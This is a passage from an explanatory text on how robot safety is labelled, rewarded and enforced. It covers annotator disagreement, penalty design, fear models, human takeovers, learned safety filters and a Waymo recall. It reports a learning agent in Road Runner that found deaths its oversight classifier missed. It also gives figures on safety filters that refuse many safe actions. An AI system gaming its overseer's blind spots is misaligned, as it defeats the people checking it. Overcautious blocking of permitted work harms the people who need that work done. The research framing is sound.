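Some of the errors may come from the labels. The labelling rule used the simulator's data and counted a frame as a failure if the robot was touching the forbidden object, directly or through something else, or if the object had toppled. If the arm had pushed the bottle aside and left it standing, that was a failure under the prompt but not under the labelling rule. A single image also can't show that a standing bottle has moved.

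Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models might be useful as rough annotators but were too unreliable to define failure for a robot at work. They instead trained the paper's safety filter using distances from the simulator. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, so current models may well do better.

Using AI annotators doesn't remove disagreement either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several language models that labelled text from a chatbot safety dataset. Any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples, even when both models came from the same family. A team that uses a single AI annotator gets consistent labels, but another model would have labelled some of the samples differently.

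### What happens to disagreement

Most training methods need one label per example, so teams have to resolve disagreements between labelers. They may take the majority answer, discuss the example until everyone agrees, let a senior person decide, or drop the example.

Combining several people's ratings into one label removes information. Suppose 15 people rate the danger in a scene from 1 to 5, and six choose 2, five choose 4 and four choose 5. The most common rating is 2, although nine people rated the danger very high or extreme. A majority vote among three annotators can similarly discard the label of the only one who noticed a knife.

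Split votes are also common outside the household videos of Pu and colleagues. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software rather than robots, had three people label each item. Of the 243 items it kept, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. Keeping only the unanimous items would have removed almost a third of the 243.

Dropping contested examples can make a classifier look much better. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed annotators the path a self-driving system planned and the path an expert driver took, and asked whether the planned path added a threat. They then trained small vision-language models on the answers. One model scored 72% on the test, and 100% after the researchers removed scenes on which the three main annotators disagreed. The published scores imply that the test had only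 about 25 scenes before the filtering and 14 after it.

Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the remaining errors came from ambiguous labels, and that the model had learned the main rule. But their examples of disagreement suggest another explanation. In one, the planned path drifts towards traffic cones, and in another it drifts onto the double yellow lines. Some annotators thought the drift was too small to matter or missed it because they hadn't used the magnifier, but the researchers count both as real threats. At least some contested scenes therefore show dangers that are easy to overlook, and a filter that keeps only unanimous scenes would drop them.

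If a team filters its data before splitting it into training and test sets, these dangers disappear from both. The classifier never learns from them, and its test score goes up because the test no longer includes them. The robot will still meet such scenes at work, and its classifier will still score them. SafeCasa did something similar, leaving the unclear episodes out of the test and building the training clips around the four agreed causes.

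It is reasonable to resolve some disagreements, because they can come from a vague rule. The annotators for *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test of how early models recognise risk in videos, disagreed about a car slowly drifting out of its lane. Some thought the risk began with the first small deviation, and others thought it began only when the car got close to the one next to it. The team rewrote the guideline so that annotators would choose the earliest point at which a reasonable observer could identify the risk. This makes the labels more consistent, and it also means whoever wrote the guideline decided how early a warning should come.

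Training can also make annotators more consistent. Two of the three researchers who labelled scenes for Sun and colleagues were at first about as inconsistent as people from outside the project, but they became much more consistent after the team added worked examples to the instructions. The three eventually gave the same answer in 79% of scenes, with a kappa of 0.71, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A high kappa therefore partly reflects how well the annotators have learned one person's idea of danger.

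Agreement can be higher still when the annotators have similar backgrounds. Chang and colleagues had three graduate students, all with some background in safety and robotics, independently judge 100 recorded episodes from the household tests. The students reached a kappa of 0.96. This is good evidence that the labels are repeatable, but it doesn't show that parents or people who use wheelchairs would give the same answers.

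Some labelling procedures make it impossible to measure agreement between labellers. For *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, four undergraduates each labelled a separate quarter of the images. Two of them then reviewed all 500, and the project lead settled the cases they couldn't agree on. The paper says it reports no agreement figure for this reason, and it warns that scores on subjective questions such as severity measure only how closely answers match the project's final labels.

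### Keeping the spread of answers

Some teams preserve the disagreement. Shree and colleagues trained their models on the full spread of the 15 ratings. In the example with six votes for 2, five for 4 and four for 5, the model would learn to give those ratings 40%, 33% and 27%. But they scored the models against the most common rating, so a model that reproduced the spread perfectly would get no extra credit on that test for reflecting the nine higher votes.

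*AURA-Eval* stores the individual labels separately from the final ones, so later users can apply a different rule. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a test for self-driving models, allows several correct answers. Annotators list every acceptable combination of speed and steering for a scene, and one measure of agreement gives partial credit when two lists overlap. Three reviewers must agree on the final list, so it preserves the range of acceptable actions but not a lone objection to one of them. Sun and colleagues let annotators answer "not sure" but excluded those scenes when they measured agreement and tested their models.

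The most obvious cost is paying several people to label each example. Shree and colleagues needed about 15,000 ratings for roughly 1,000 images. But labelling can be quick. Sun and colleagues report that one person can label their 151 scenes in less than 20 minutes, so a few more annotators would have cost little. Training annotators takes longer, and the researchers didn't have time to train the two people from outside the project.

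Another drawback of keeping all the answers is that somebody has to turn them into an action. If three out of 15 people consider a scene extremely dangerous, the robot still has to stop or carry on. That decision moves from the annotation team to the engineers who set the threshold. The engineers seem better placed to make it, because they can weigh a minority's warning against the consequences of a false alarm. With a majority label, they may never find out that there was a warning.

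### Whose judgement the labels record

None of this helps if all the annotators overlook the same danger, so it matters who they are. The best evidence on who overlooks dangers comes from tests in which drivers watch road videos and respond when they notice a hazard. According to *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, many studies have found that young, inexperienced drivers respond more slowly than experienced ones, although some have not. Drivers who respond more slowly also tend to have more crashes, which suggests that the tests measure something relevant to real driving. Because the slower group is both young and inexperienced, these studies can't separate the effects of age and experience.

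There is less evidence on culture. *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* cites earlier findings that drivers in different regions perceive hazards differently, which may reflect different roads as well as different attitudes. Written rules can also come from a particular place. Sun and colleagues, who work in Shanghai, took their list of 32 driving threats from California's official driver handbook.

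These driving studies mostly measure how quickly people notice a hazard. Labellers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two people who both notice the knife on the counter may disagree about whether a robot should keep working near it. More experienced annotators should be better at noticing hazards, but their experience doesn't settle how much risk other people ought to accept.

A team could check how much its choice of annotators matters by having different groups label the same recordings. Castro, Muela and colleagues (2020) used this design for traffic in *Hazard Perception and Prediction test*. They asked 30 pedestrians, 14 cyclists, 13 novice drivers and 22 experienced drivers to predict hazards and estimate risk in videos filmed on foot, from a bicycle and from a car. For a household robot, the groups might be parents, older people and the engineers who built it.

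## How rewards and penalties define danger

Labeling a scene as dangerous doesn't specify how much time or progress a robot should give up to avoid the danger. Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning have to set that tradeoff with numbers. The robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, tries out actions, and software assigns each one a number called a reward. A delivery robot might get a large reward for arriving and lose a little for every second on the way. The training algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward on average, so the robot learns to avoid danger only to the extent that danger lowers that total.

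### A penalty or a budget

Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. Alternatively, they can count harm separately, as a cost, and limit how much of it the robot may run up. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, give the standard form of the problem with a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

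rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is the cost. E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The designers fix the budget, d, before training begins.

Suppose the delivery robot can save time by cutting through a play area. The shortcut adds 0.2 to the reward for the run but carries a 0.001 chance of bumping into someone, while the longer route has no risk. If the penalty for contact is P, the shortcut changes the expected reward by 0.2 − 0.001 × P. That is positive for any penalty under 200, so the robot takes the shortcut every time. A penalty of 100 wouldn't keep the robot out of the play area, even though it is 500 times the gain from the shortcut.

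If the designers instead set a budget of 0.0005 contacts per run, the robot may take the shortcut on half its runs, since taking it every time would use twice that budget. Over 2,000 runs it would cross the play area 1,000 times and hit one person on average.

Training software often enforces a budget through an adjustable penalty, raising it when the robot's average is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. In this example the penalty would settle at about 200, where the two routes are equally good and the robot can mix them. Fixed penalties and budgets produce different behavior when the task changes. If the company starts to value speed more and the shortcut becomes worth 0.4, a robot with a fixed penalty of 250 goes from never taking it to always taking it, while a robot with a budget still takes it half the time. But a budget can also permit contacts that bring little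 benefit. If the shortcut were worth only 0.001, the robot might still use its permitted contacts on it, whereas any fixed penalty above 1 would stop it.

The designers who choose the penalty, or the cost and its limit d, usually also define the event that triggers it. If every contact has a cost of 1, bumping into a toddler counts the same as bumping into a football. Setting a separate limit for each type of cost can help, and according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, a training method called SafeVLA does this. A designer could then allow some scratched furniture but far less contact with people.

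The cost may come from a learned model. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a network predicts the probability that a robot arm will touch an obstacle at each of its next eight steps, so dangers that involve no contact add nothing to the cost. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score scenes against a written rubric, which can cover more than contact. Its developers argue that limits on average cost often leave some violations or make the robot too timid. They therefore train the robot to pursue reward where it can still stay safe, and to recover when it nears danger. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. Someone still has to write the rubric, and the model has to apply it correctly. The AI annotators that Tabbara and colleagues tested often failed to do so.

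### How large a penalty

Choosing a penalty for collisions amounts to choosing how often a robot may hit someone for the sake of speed, but researchers have rarely calculated penalties that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined rewards from published research on self-driving. In seven of the nine that allowed the comparison, a car that crashes halfway to its destination receives a higher total reward than a car that stays parked.

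Researchers calculated, for nine rewards, how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Even the strictest reward would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The drunk teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither comes close to explaining the gap.

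Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had set their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the car drove well enough. Designers have a reasonable motive for keeping penalties small, because a car that still drives badly and is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

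Hu and colleagues calculate a penalty instead. They assume that once a car has passed the point of no return, a violation follows within H steps. The penalty must then be large enough that even the most rewarding path to a violation scores lower than the least rewarding safe path. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, that γ is 0.99 and that H is 10. The car can collect at most about 9.6 before the violation, and after discounting, a penalty of about 10.6 cancels that out. (Their full formula adds a term for predicted danger.)

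This works for a car that is certain to crash, but not for the play area, where 999 in 1,000 shortcuts end well. The expected penalty there is 10.6 times 0.001, or about 0.01, far less than the 0.2 that the robot gains. This kind of calculation cannot replace a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

Designers also decide which harms get a penalty, and Knox and colleagues point out that leaving a harm out of the reward makes the robot indifferent to it. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, used the same safety penalties in every task for large movements, abrupt changes of movement, collisions, and excessive force on the robot. These penalties protect the robot and, to some extent, anyone next to it, but they would not stop it from gently setting a soft toy on a lit burner.

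Penalising behaviour that merely tends to be dangerous can also backfire. One driving reward reviewed by Knox and colleagues penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

### Learning from catastrophes

Even a very large penalty can fail, because the robot may forget it. Training relies mostly on the robot's recent experience. Once the robot has learned to avoid crashes, they make up a tiny share of that experience, and the network that estimates the value of each action can start to underestimate how bad they are, so the robot gradually returns to actions that cause them.

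*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard learning algorithm quickly found a safe policy, but with further training it began walking uphill regardless of the danger and fell off again.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the software labels the last few situations before it "danger" and the earlier ones "safe". The fear model trains on equal numbers of both, so it always has enough dangerous examples. For a given situation, it outputs F, the probability that a catastrophe is near, and the software subtracts λ × F from the estimated value of moving into that situation. Designers choose λ, the "fear factor", and the number of situations to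 label as dangerous before each catastrophe, the "fear radius".

With a radius of 5 and a factor of 40, the player on the hill stopped falling within 14 runs. The radius mattered more in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. Five steps before the pole fell, it was often too late to keep it upright, so the researchers widened the radius to 20. They then tried Atari video games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fear model reduced lost lives. In *Seaquest*, it raised the score, but the player died about as often as without it.

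Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time near danger, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε. This guarantee is useful when a good policy rarely goes near danger. But a kitchen robot may have to work beside a hot stove for much of the day, which would make ε large and the guarantee weak.

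More recent systems keep the idea and change how they estimate fear. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), the software recalls earlier encounters to judge how dangerous the present one is. Hu and colleagues use a model that predicts what will happen next, and define fear as

F = β × ĉ + (1 − β) × σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the model's uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. An unfamiliar situation therefore counts as partly dangerous, as it did for the robot arm of Vanc and colleagues. If F goes over a threshold, an expert takes over, and the threshold drops when events surprise the model. In the simulated driving tests the expert was another trained policy, not a person.

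Hu and colleagues tested their method on 100 driving scenarios adapted from Waymo recordings to be more dangerous. Their car collided in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method and 43.8% for a standard algorithm. The expert's help during training probably accounts for part of the improvement.

The designers of all these systems still decide what counts as a catastrophe. For the Waymo scenarios, Hu and colleagues counted collisions and leaving the road as catastrophes, each with a cost of 1. The reward in the same experiment subtracted 1 for a crash but 10 for leaving the road. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses only one bit, failed or not failed. Its simulated robots survived longer on average than those of a comparison method in all 12 tasks, but the signal doesn't show whether a failure was a scratched table or a broken leg.

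A robot that learns danger from its own failures also fails to recognise many hazards at first, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a home. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cost model for a simulated maze recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous positions after 30,000 steps and needed about 500,000 to become competent.

### Learning from people who step in

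A person can teach a robot what is dangerous without an accident by stopping it in time. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a learning program play and blocked every move that would have led to a catastrophe, and the program received a penalty for each attempt. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over for the rest of the training.

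In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the program still learned to play well. The researchers also trained programs that were penalized for dangerous moves but not blocked from making them. Those programs never stopped causing catastrophes, even in *Pong*, where the penalty was larger than anything the program could win. When the researchers switched off learning in *Pong* and made the program always choose its preferred move, the attempts stopped, which suggests that forgetting had caused them.

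The results were worse in *Road Runner*, where the player could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. This rewarded the program for finding deaths that the Blocker would miss. After 16 million frames, it found one by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of a program with no oversight.

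A few wrong labels in the Blocker's training data did little harm until the program had an incentive to exploit the mistakes they caused. The researchers went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. Deaths then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Human attention is the other constraint. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time required by multiplying the time per decision by the number of observations for each catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. For *Pong* that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. A program that already avoided most catastrophes would need longer supervision because it would produce examples of danger less often. It might attempt a catastrophe once in every 100,000 observations, in which case collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

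*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a real robot hand with 16 joints. An operator presses a foot pedal to take control, and a network learns to predict the probability that the operator will do so at the next step. Training steers the hand away from situations where that probability is high. The hand picked up a Lego piece in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 of 30 for a version that also learned from takeovers but did not predict them. At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator was controlling 1.8% of recent steps, compared with 11.3% with the other version. The experiments used only one operator, who knew which version was running, and one training run per method and task.

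The operator followed a fixed rule, pressing the pedal only if the hand was about to leave its permitted workspace, had dropped the object, or was visibly losing its grip. Under that rule, a hand that held a knife firmly inside the workspace would never trigger the pedal, wherever the blade pointed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the network picks up the operator's habits and threshold for pressing the pedal, and that it might need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator. They therefore use the prediction to guide the choice of actions but keep it out of the reward, because it forecasts what an operator will do and doesn't measure harm.

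Without such a rule, people also step in for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when it stopped making progress. Depending on the participant and task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only about 52–70% of corrections. This is a problem for a method such as RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene (*UniIntervene++*, 2026). A robot trained this way could learn that hesitating next to a toddler is bad because its supervisor got impatient and took over when it hesitated.

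*UniIntervene++* uses a second learning program to time most interventions, with a human as backup. This saves labour, but it means software usually determines when the robot's behaviour has become bad enough to interrupt.

### Learning from bumps and jolts

A robot can also generate its own danger signal by driving around and recording what happens to it. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) let a 17-kilogram wheeled robot wander for 42 hours, mostly at random. Software then used the sensor readings to label collisions and bumpy ground in the recordings. A network learned to predict these events from a camera image and a series of planned movements, and the robot used the predictions to choose a route.

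The robot learned from experience that it could drive through some tall grass. A comparison robot that relied on laser measurements treated the grass as a wall, turned in a full circle looking for a way out, and gave up. In the urban test, both robots reached the goal on all 25 runs, but the first robot kept to the paved paths without being told to.

People still defined the events. In town, the researchers counted a collision when the laser detected a nearby obstacle, because they didn't want the robot to damage property. Off-road, where the laser mistook grass for obstacles, they counted a collision when the robot's motion dropped suddenly. The robot's user then sets how much smooth ground matters compared with reaching the goal.

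Kahn and colleagues state two conditions for the method. The robot can learn only about events it has experienced and its sensors can measure, and it must be acceptable for those events to happen. Their tests involved no pedestrians or cars. If the robot had driven over a nest of young hares in the tall grass, its motion sensor would probably have recorded a smooth ride, and the software would have labelled the grass as safe. The robot gets no penalty for harming anything too small or soft to jolt it, so more hours of driving would only make it more confident that such ground is safe.

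Newer systems have refined the labels without removing this limit. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a system that scores the ground using the robot's body and motion sensors and keeps learning as the robot drives. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of turning a driven route into labels. One marks only the strip under the wheels as passable, another extends the label to the whole surface around the strip, and the third extends it to areas with similar visual features.

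On a live test route, the two methods that extended the label needed fewer human interventions than a model trained on people's labels, and the best drove itself over 99% of the route. So a robot's own experience can be a better guide than human judgement to where it can drive. But the operator's interventions don't measure whether it *should* drive there.

Bonilla and colleagues also warn that the labels depend on the machine that collected them. If a heavy vehicle crushes a bush, its data will label bushes as passable, and a smaller robot that learns from that data may get stuck. Their own test robot was much smaller than the all-terrain vehicle that collected its training data, but this evidently didn't ruin the results on that route. Ground that nobody has driven on is harder to label, since a driver may have had no reason to go there. When the researchers extended labels to whole surfaces,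 they marked only the sky as definitely impassable and left other undriven areas unlabelled.

### Guessing the rule from what experts avoid

A robot can learn what is dangerous from people who already do the job safely, without crashing or needing someone to step in. *TravSUITE* (Triest and Shaban, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to teach an off-road vehicle how heavily to penalize different kinds of ground. The software uses driven routes to infer the penalties that would make those routes sensible choices. A related method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is used to find prohibitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using records of what experts did to infer the unstated constraints they follow.

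Suppose a human courier makes 500 deliveries and always goes around the play area. Perhaps the company forbids crossing it, or forbids it only when children are there. The courier may be avoiding the grass, or the gate may be locked. These explanations fit the 500 deliveries equally well, but whether the robot should cross an empty play area with an open gate depends on which one is true.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual way to narrow down the possibilities. The software treats the reward as known and searches for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the experts' behaviour. If the courier avoided the play area even though crossing it would have saved time, the software infers that crossing is forbidden. If the courier also never drove through a pond that lay on no useful route, the software leaves the pond permitted,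 because no prohibition is needed to explain why the courier avoided it.

Forbidding everything the experts never did would rule out the pond, but it would also rule out a footpath that opened last week. If the assumed reward omits something, such as the courier's dislike of cobbles, the software may wrongly infer that cobbles are forbidden.

Learning the reward and the prohibitions together doesn't solve the problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that behaviour no longer reveals the expert's reward in the usual way once a constraint limits what the expert does. For example, recordings of a driver who always travels at exactly the speed limit would look the same whether the driver wanted to go slightly faster or twice as fast.

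Better demonstrations can help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes software that chooses the start and end points for the next demonstration based on what is still uncertain. With a robot arm, this method located a forbidden region with fewer errors than choosing the points at random. For the courier, it might mean requesting a demonstration of a delivery to the far side of the play area.

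Other researchers try to learn more from safe examples. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does this for quadcopter collision avoidance. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) estimates how safe each situation is, including situations that no expert entered, rather than searching for a minimal set of rules. Those estimates matter most for rare dangers, because the demonstrations provide the least evidence about them.

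### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was in the car and nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles, its entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that such a collision could occur with a pole or similar permanent object if four conditions held together:

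- The object stood inside the road area, and Waymo's map showed no "hard road edge" separating it from the part where cars can drive.
- The perception system had "assigned a low damage score to the object".
- The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There were "no other objects near the pole" that the car would react to and avoid.

The score's name suggests that it estimates how much harm a collision would do, but in the filing Waymo does not define the score or explain how the software produced it or why a pole could get a low one. The filing lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

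As a remedy, Waymo updated the software to improve the car's response to poles and similar objects, but did not say whether this changed the damage score. It also added hard road edges to the map between such objects and the drivable surface, and by June 6 every affected car was using the new map. The map change should protect the car even when the score is wrong, but only around poles that the mapmakers have found.

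## From a danger label to an overridden action

Penalties and budgets shape what a robot learns to do, but they don't stop a dangerous action once the robot is at work. To stop one, engineers can add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to failure. The filter works the same way whether the action comes from a learned policy, a planner or a person with a remote control.

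### Working backwards from failure

The designers first choose the failure set, the set of states they consider unacceptable. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and speed. A function h then gives each state a number, negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. In simple cases, h measures the distance to the edge of the set. The function works like a danger classifier, except that low numbers mean danger.

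By the time h is negative, the failure has already happened. The robot has to act at the last moment when it can still avoid the failure, and a second function, the value function V, identifies that moment:

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

Here a is an action, and f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes it in state s. The "max" picks the action with the best future, and the "min" takes the lower of that future's value and the present h. V(s) is therefore the lowest h the robot will meet from now on if it behaves as safely as it can. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a robot with a negative V(s) as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts".

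A computer can find V by setting it equal to h everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round marks the states from which every action leads straight into the failure set. The second marks the states from which every action leads to one of those, and so on until V stops changing.

Before the robot carries out an action, the filter looks up the value of the state that would follow. If the value is above a small margin, ε, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the safest action available, the one with the highest value.

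Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second straight towards a person who is standing still. It can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop. The designers use Farooq and colleagues' rule for TIAGo's recordings, that anything closer than 0.35 metres is unsafe, so h is the distance to the person in metres minus 0.35.

| Distance to the person | h now | Distance left if the robot brakes now | V |
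|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.65 | 1.00 m | 0.65 |
| 1.50 m | 1.15 | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| 1.35 m | 1.00 | 0.35 m | 0 |
| 1.20 m | 0.85 | 0.20 m | −0.15 |

At 1.20 metres the value of h still looks safe, but the robot can no longer stop in time, because it has to start braking at 1.35 metres. If the designers also count TIAGo's "potentially unsafe" distances (up to 0.80 metres) as failure, the robot has to start braking at 1.80 metres, even though its brakes and the person haven't changed.

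If the perception system labels the person as something harmless, such as a curtain that the robot may push through, h never drops below zero for that object, so V stays positive and the robot never brakes.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that a robot that starts outside the doomed states and follows the safest policy never enters the failure set. This mathematical guarantee covers only the failure set that the designers supplied, and according to *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), standard methods assume that the designers specified it perfectly in advance.

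The guarantee also requires the robot to move as f predicts. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the robot would need 2 metres to stop, and a filter designed only for dry floors would act too late. Designers can allow for some error by specifying which disturbances the filter must withstand, such as outside forces up to a certain size (*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, 2026).

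### Learning the failure set from images

Distance is easy to put into a formula, but many household failures aren't. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of sweets spilling from an open bag. A formula for h would need the position of sweets that the camera can't see, and f would have to predict how a soft bag moves. The researchers replaced both with learned models, in a design they call a latent safety filter:

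1. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and learns to predict how the list changes after each action. This takes the place of f.
2. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns h from the latent states and the labels.
3. The software learns V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more at this stage.

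In the first test, a simulated car had to steer round an obstacle, and the researchers could calculate exactly which starting points still allowed it to. From 250 of those points, the learned safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times. A version that had the car's exact position and the true failure set avoided it 246 times. The team then trained a world model only on recordings in which the car went straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a collision as unavoidable wherever the car could avoid it only by turning right.

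In the second test, a simulated arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as it didn't knock them over, so a ban on contact would have been too strict. In one failed run, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while h turned negative at step 28, when they had fallen. The researchers ran the arm from 50 starting positions with each filter. The rival filter, SQRL, estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold.

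| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The unfiltered arm had trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but it still knocked them over in more than a third of the runs. The latent filter did better than SQRL on this measure by only a few runs. Its clearer advantage over SQRL is that it didn't stop the arm from working.

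The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles, and any spilled sweet counted as a failure. The team recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 that lifted the bag cleanly and 150 that spilled, and labelled the images by hand. They also trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations with the bag's opening sealed, so it learned to lift the bag by the other end. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. The filter reduced that to four runs, three of which lost a single Skittle. A well-trained policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter.

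The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the software recognised the new bags as similar but wrongly predicted how they would move. They say that even a perfectly computed filter could give an assurance only relative to the data behind its world model and classifier, and that their working version has no formal guarantee. Some newer filters also step in when a situation looks unfamiliar.

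The world model also needs examples of failure to predict it, and examples of spilled sweets are easier to collect than examples of serious accidents. Nakamura and colleagues think vision-language models could take over the labelling, although the ones tested as annotators so far have missed many failures.

### Dangers the robot can't sense

Correct labels are of little use if the robot's sensors don't detect the danger, as Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy found in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). They had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, and defined failure as an average wax temperature above 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels. A filter that received both infrared and ordinary colour images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one that received only colour images failed to lift it in 17.

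Wax changes appearance as it melts, so the colour images contained some information about its temperature. A simple classifier that used them was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot. But when the researchers gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 98% for infrared.

The colour-only filter often intervened well before the wax overheated, but its safety policy then left the pan where it was, so the main problem was an ineffective response rather than a late warning. In one recording the researchers examined, the world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

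The researchers partly fixed this by training another world model to predict infrared images as well as colour ones, but giving it only colour images as input. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using an infrared camera during them. The filter still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened less consistently and, on average, earlier than the filter with infrared.

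Some dangers become visible only once the harm is done. In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle contains any, while a touch sensor on the gripper helps distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one, while the model with touch did so once.

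The researchers then used recorded spills to calibrate each filter's threshold so that it would let through only about 12% of them. To meet that target, the camera-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch only had to block those at 24% or more. With each filter, the full bottle spilled in 7 of 50 trials. When the bottle was empty, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours, compared with 18% for the camera-only filter.

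### Refusing safe actions

Calibration can limit how many dangers even a poor filter misses, but the filter may then interrupt much of the robot's ordinary work. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this effect in a simulated maze containing one randomly placed block. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal, and the filter checked each action and braked the ball if it predicted contact with a wall or the block.

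The team compared three ways of using the same kind of safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to miss about 2% of hazards.

| Where the labels enter | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that the filter missed | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to a finished world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 32% | 12% | 32% |
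| A separate network trained only on the labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate network, those figures fell to 6% and 1%. (For these runs the network used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

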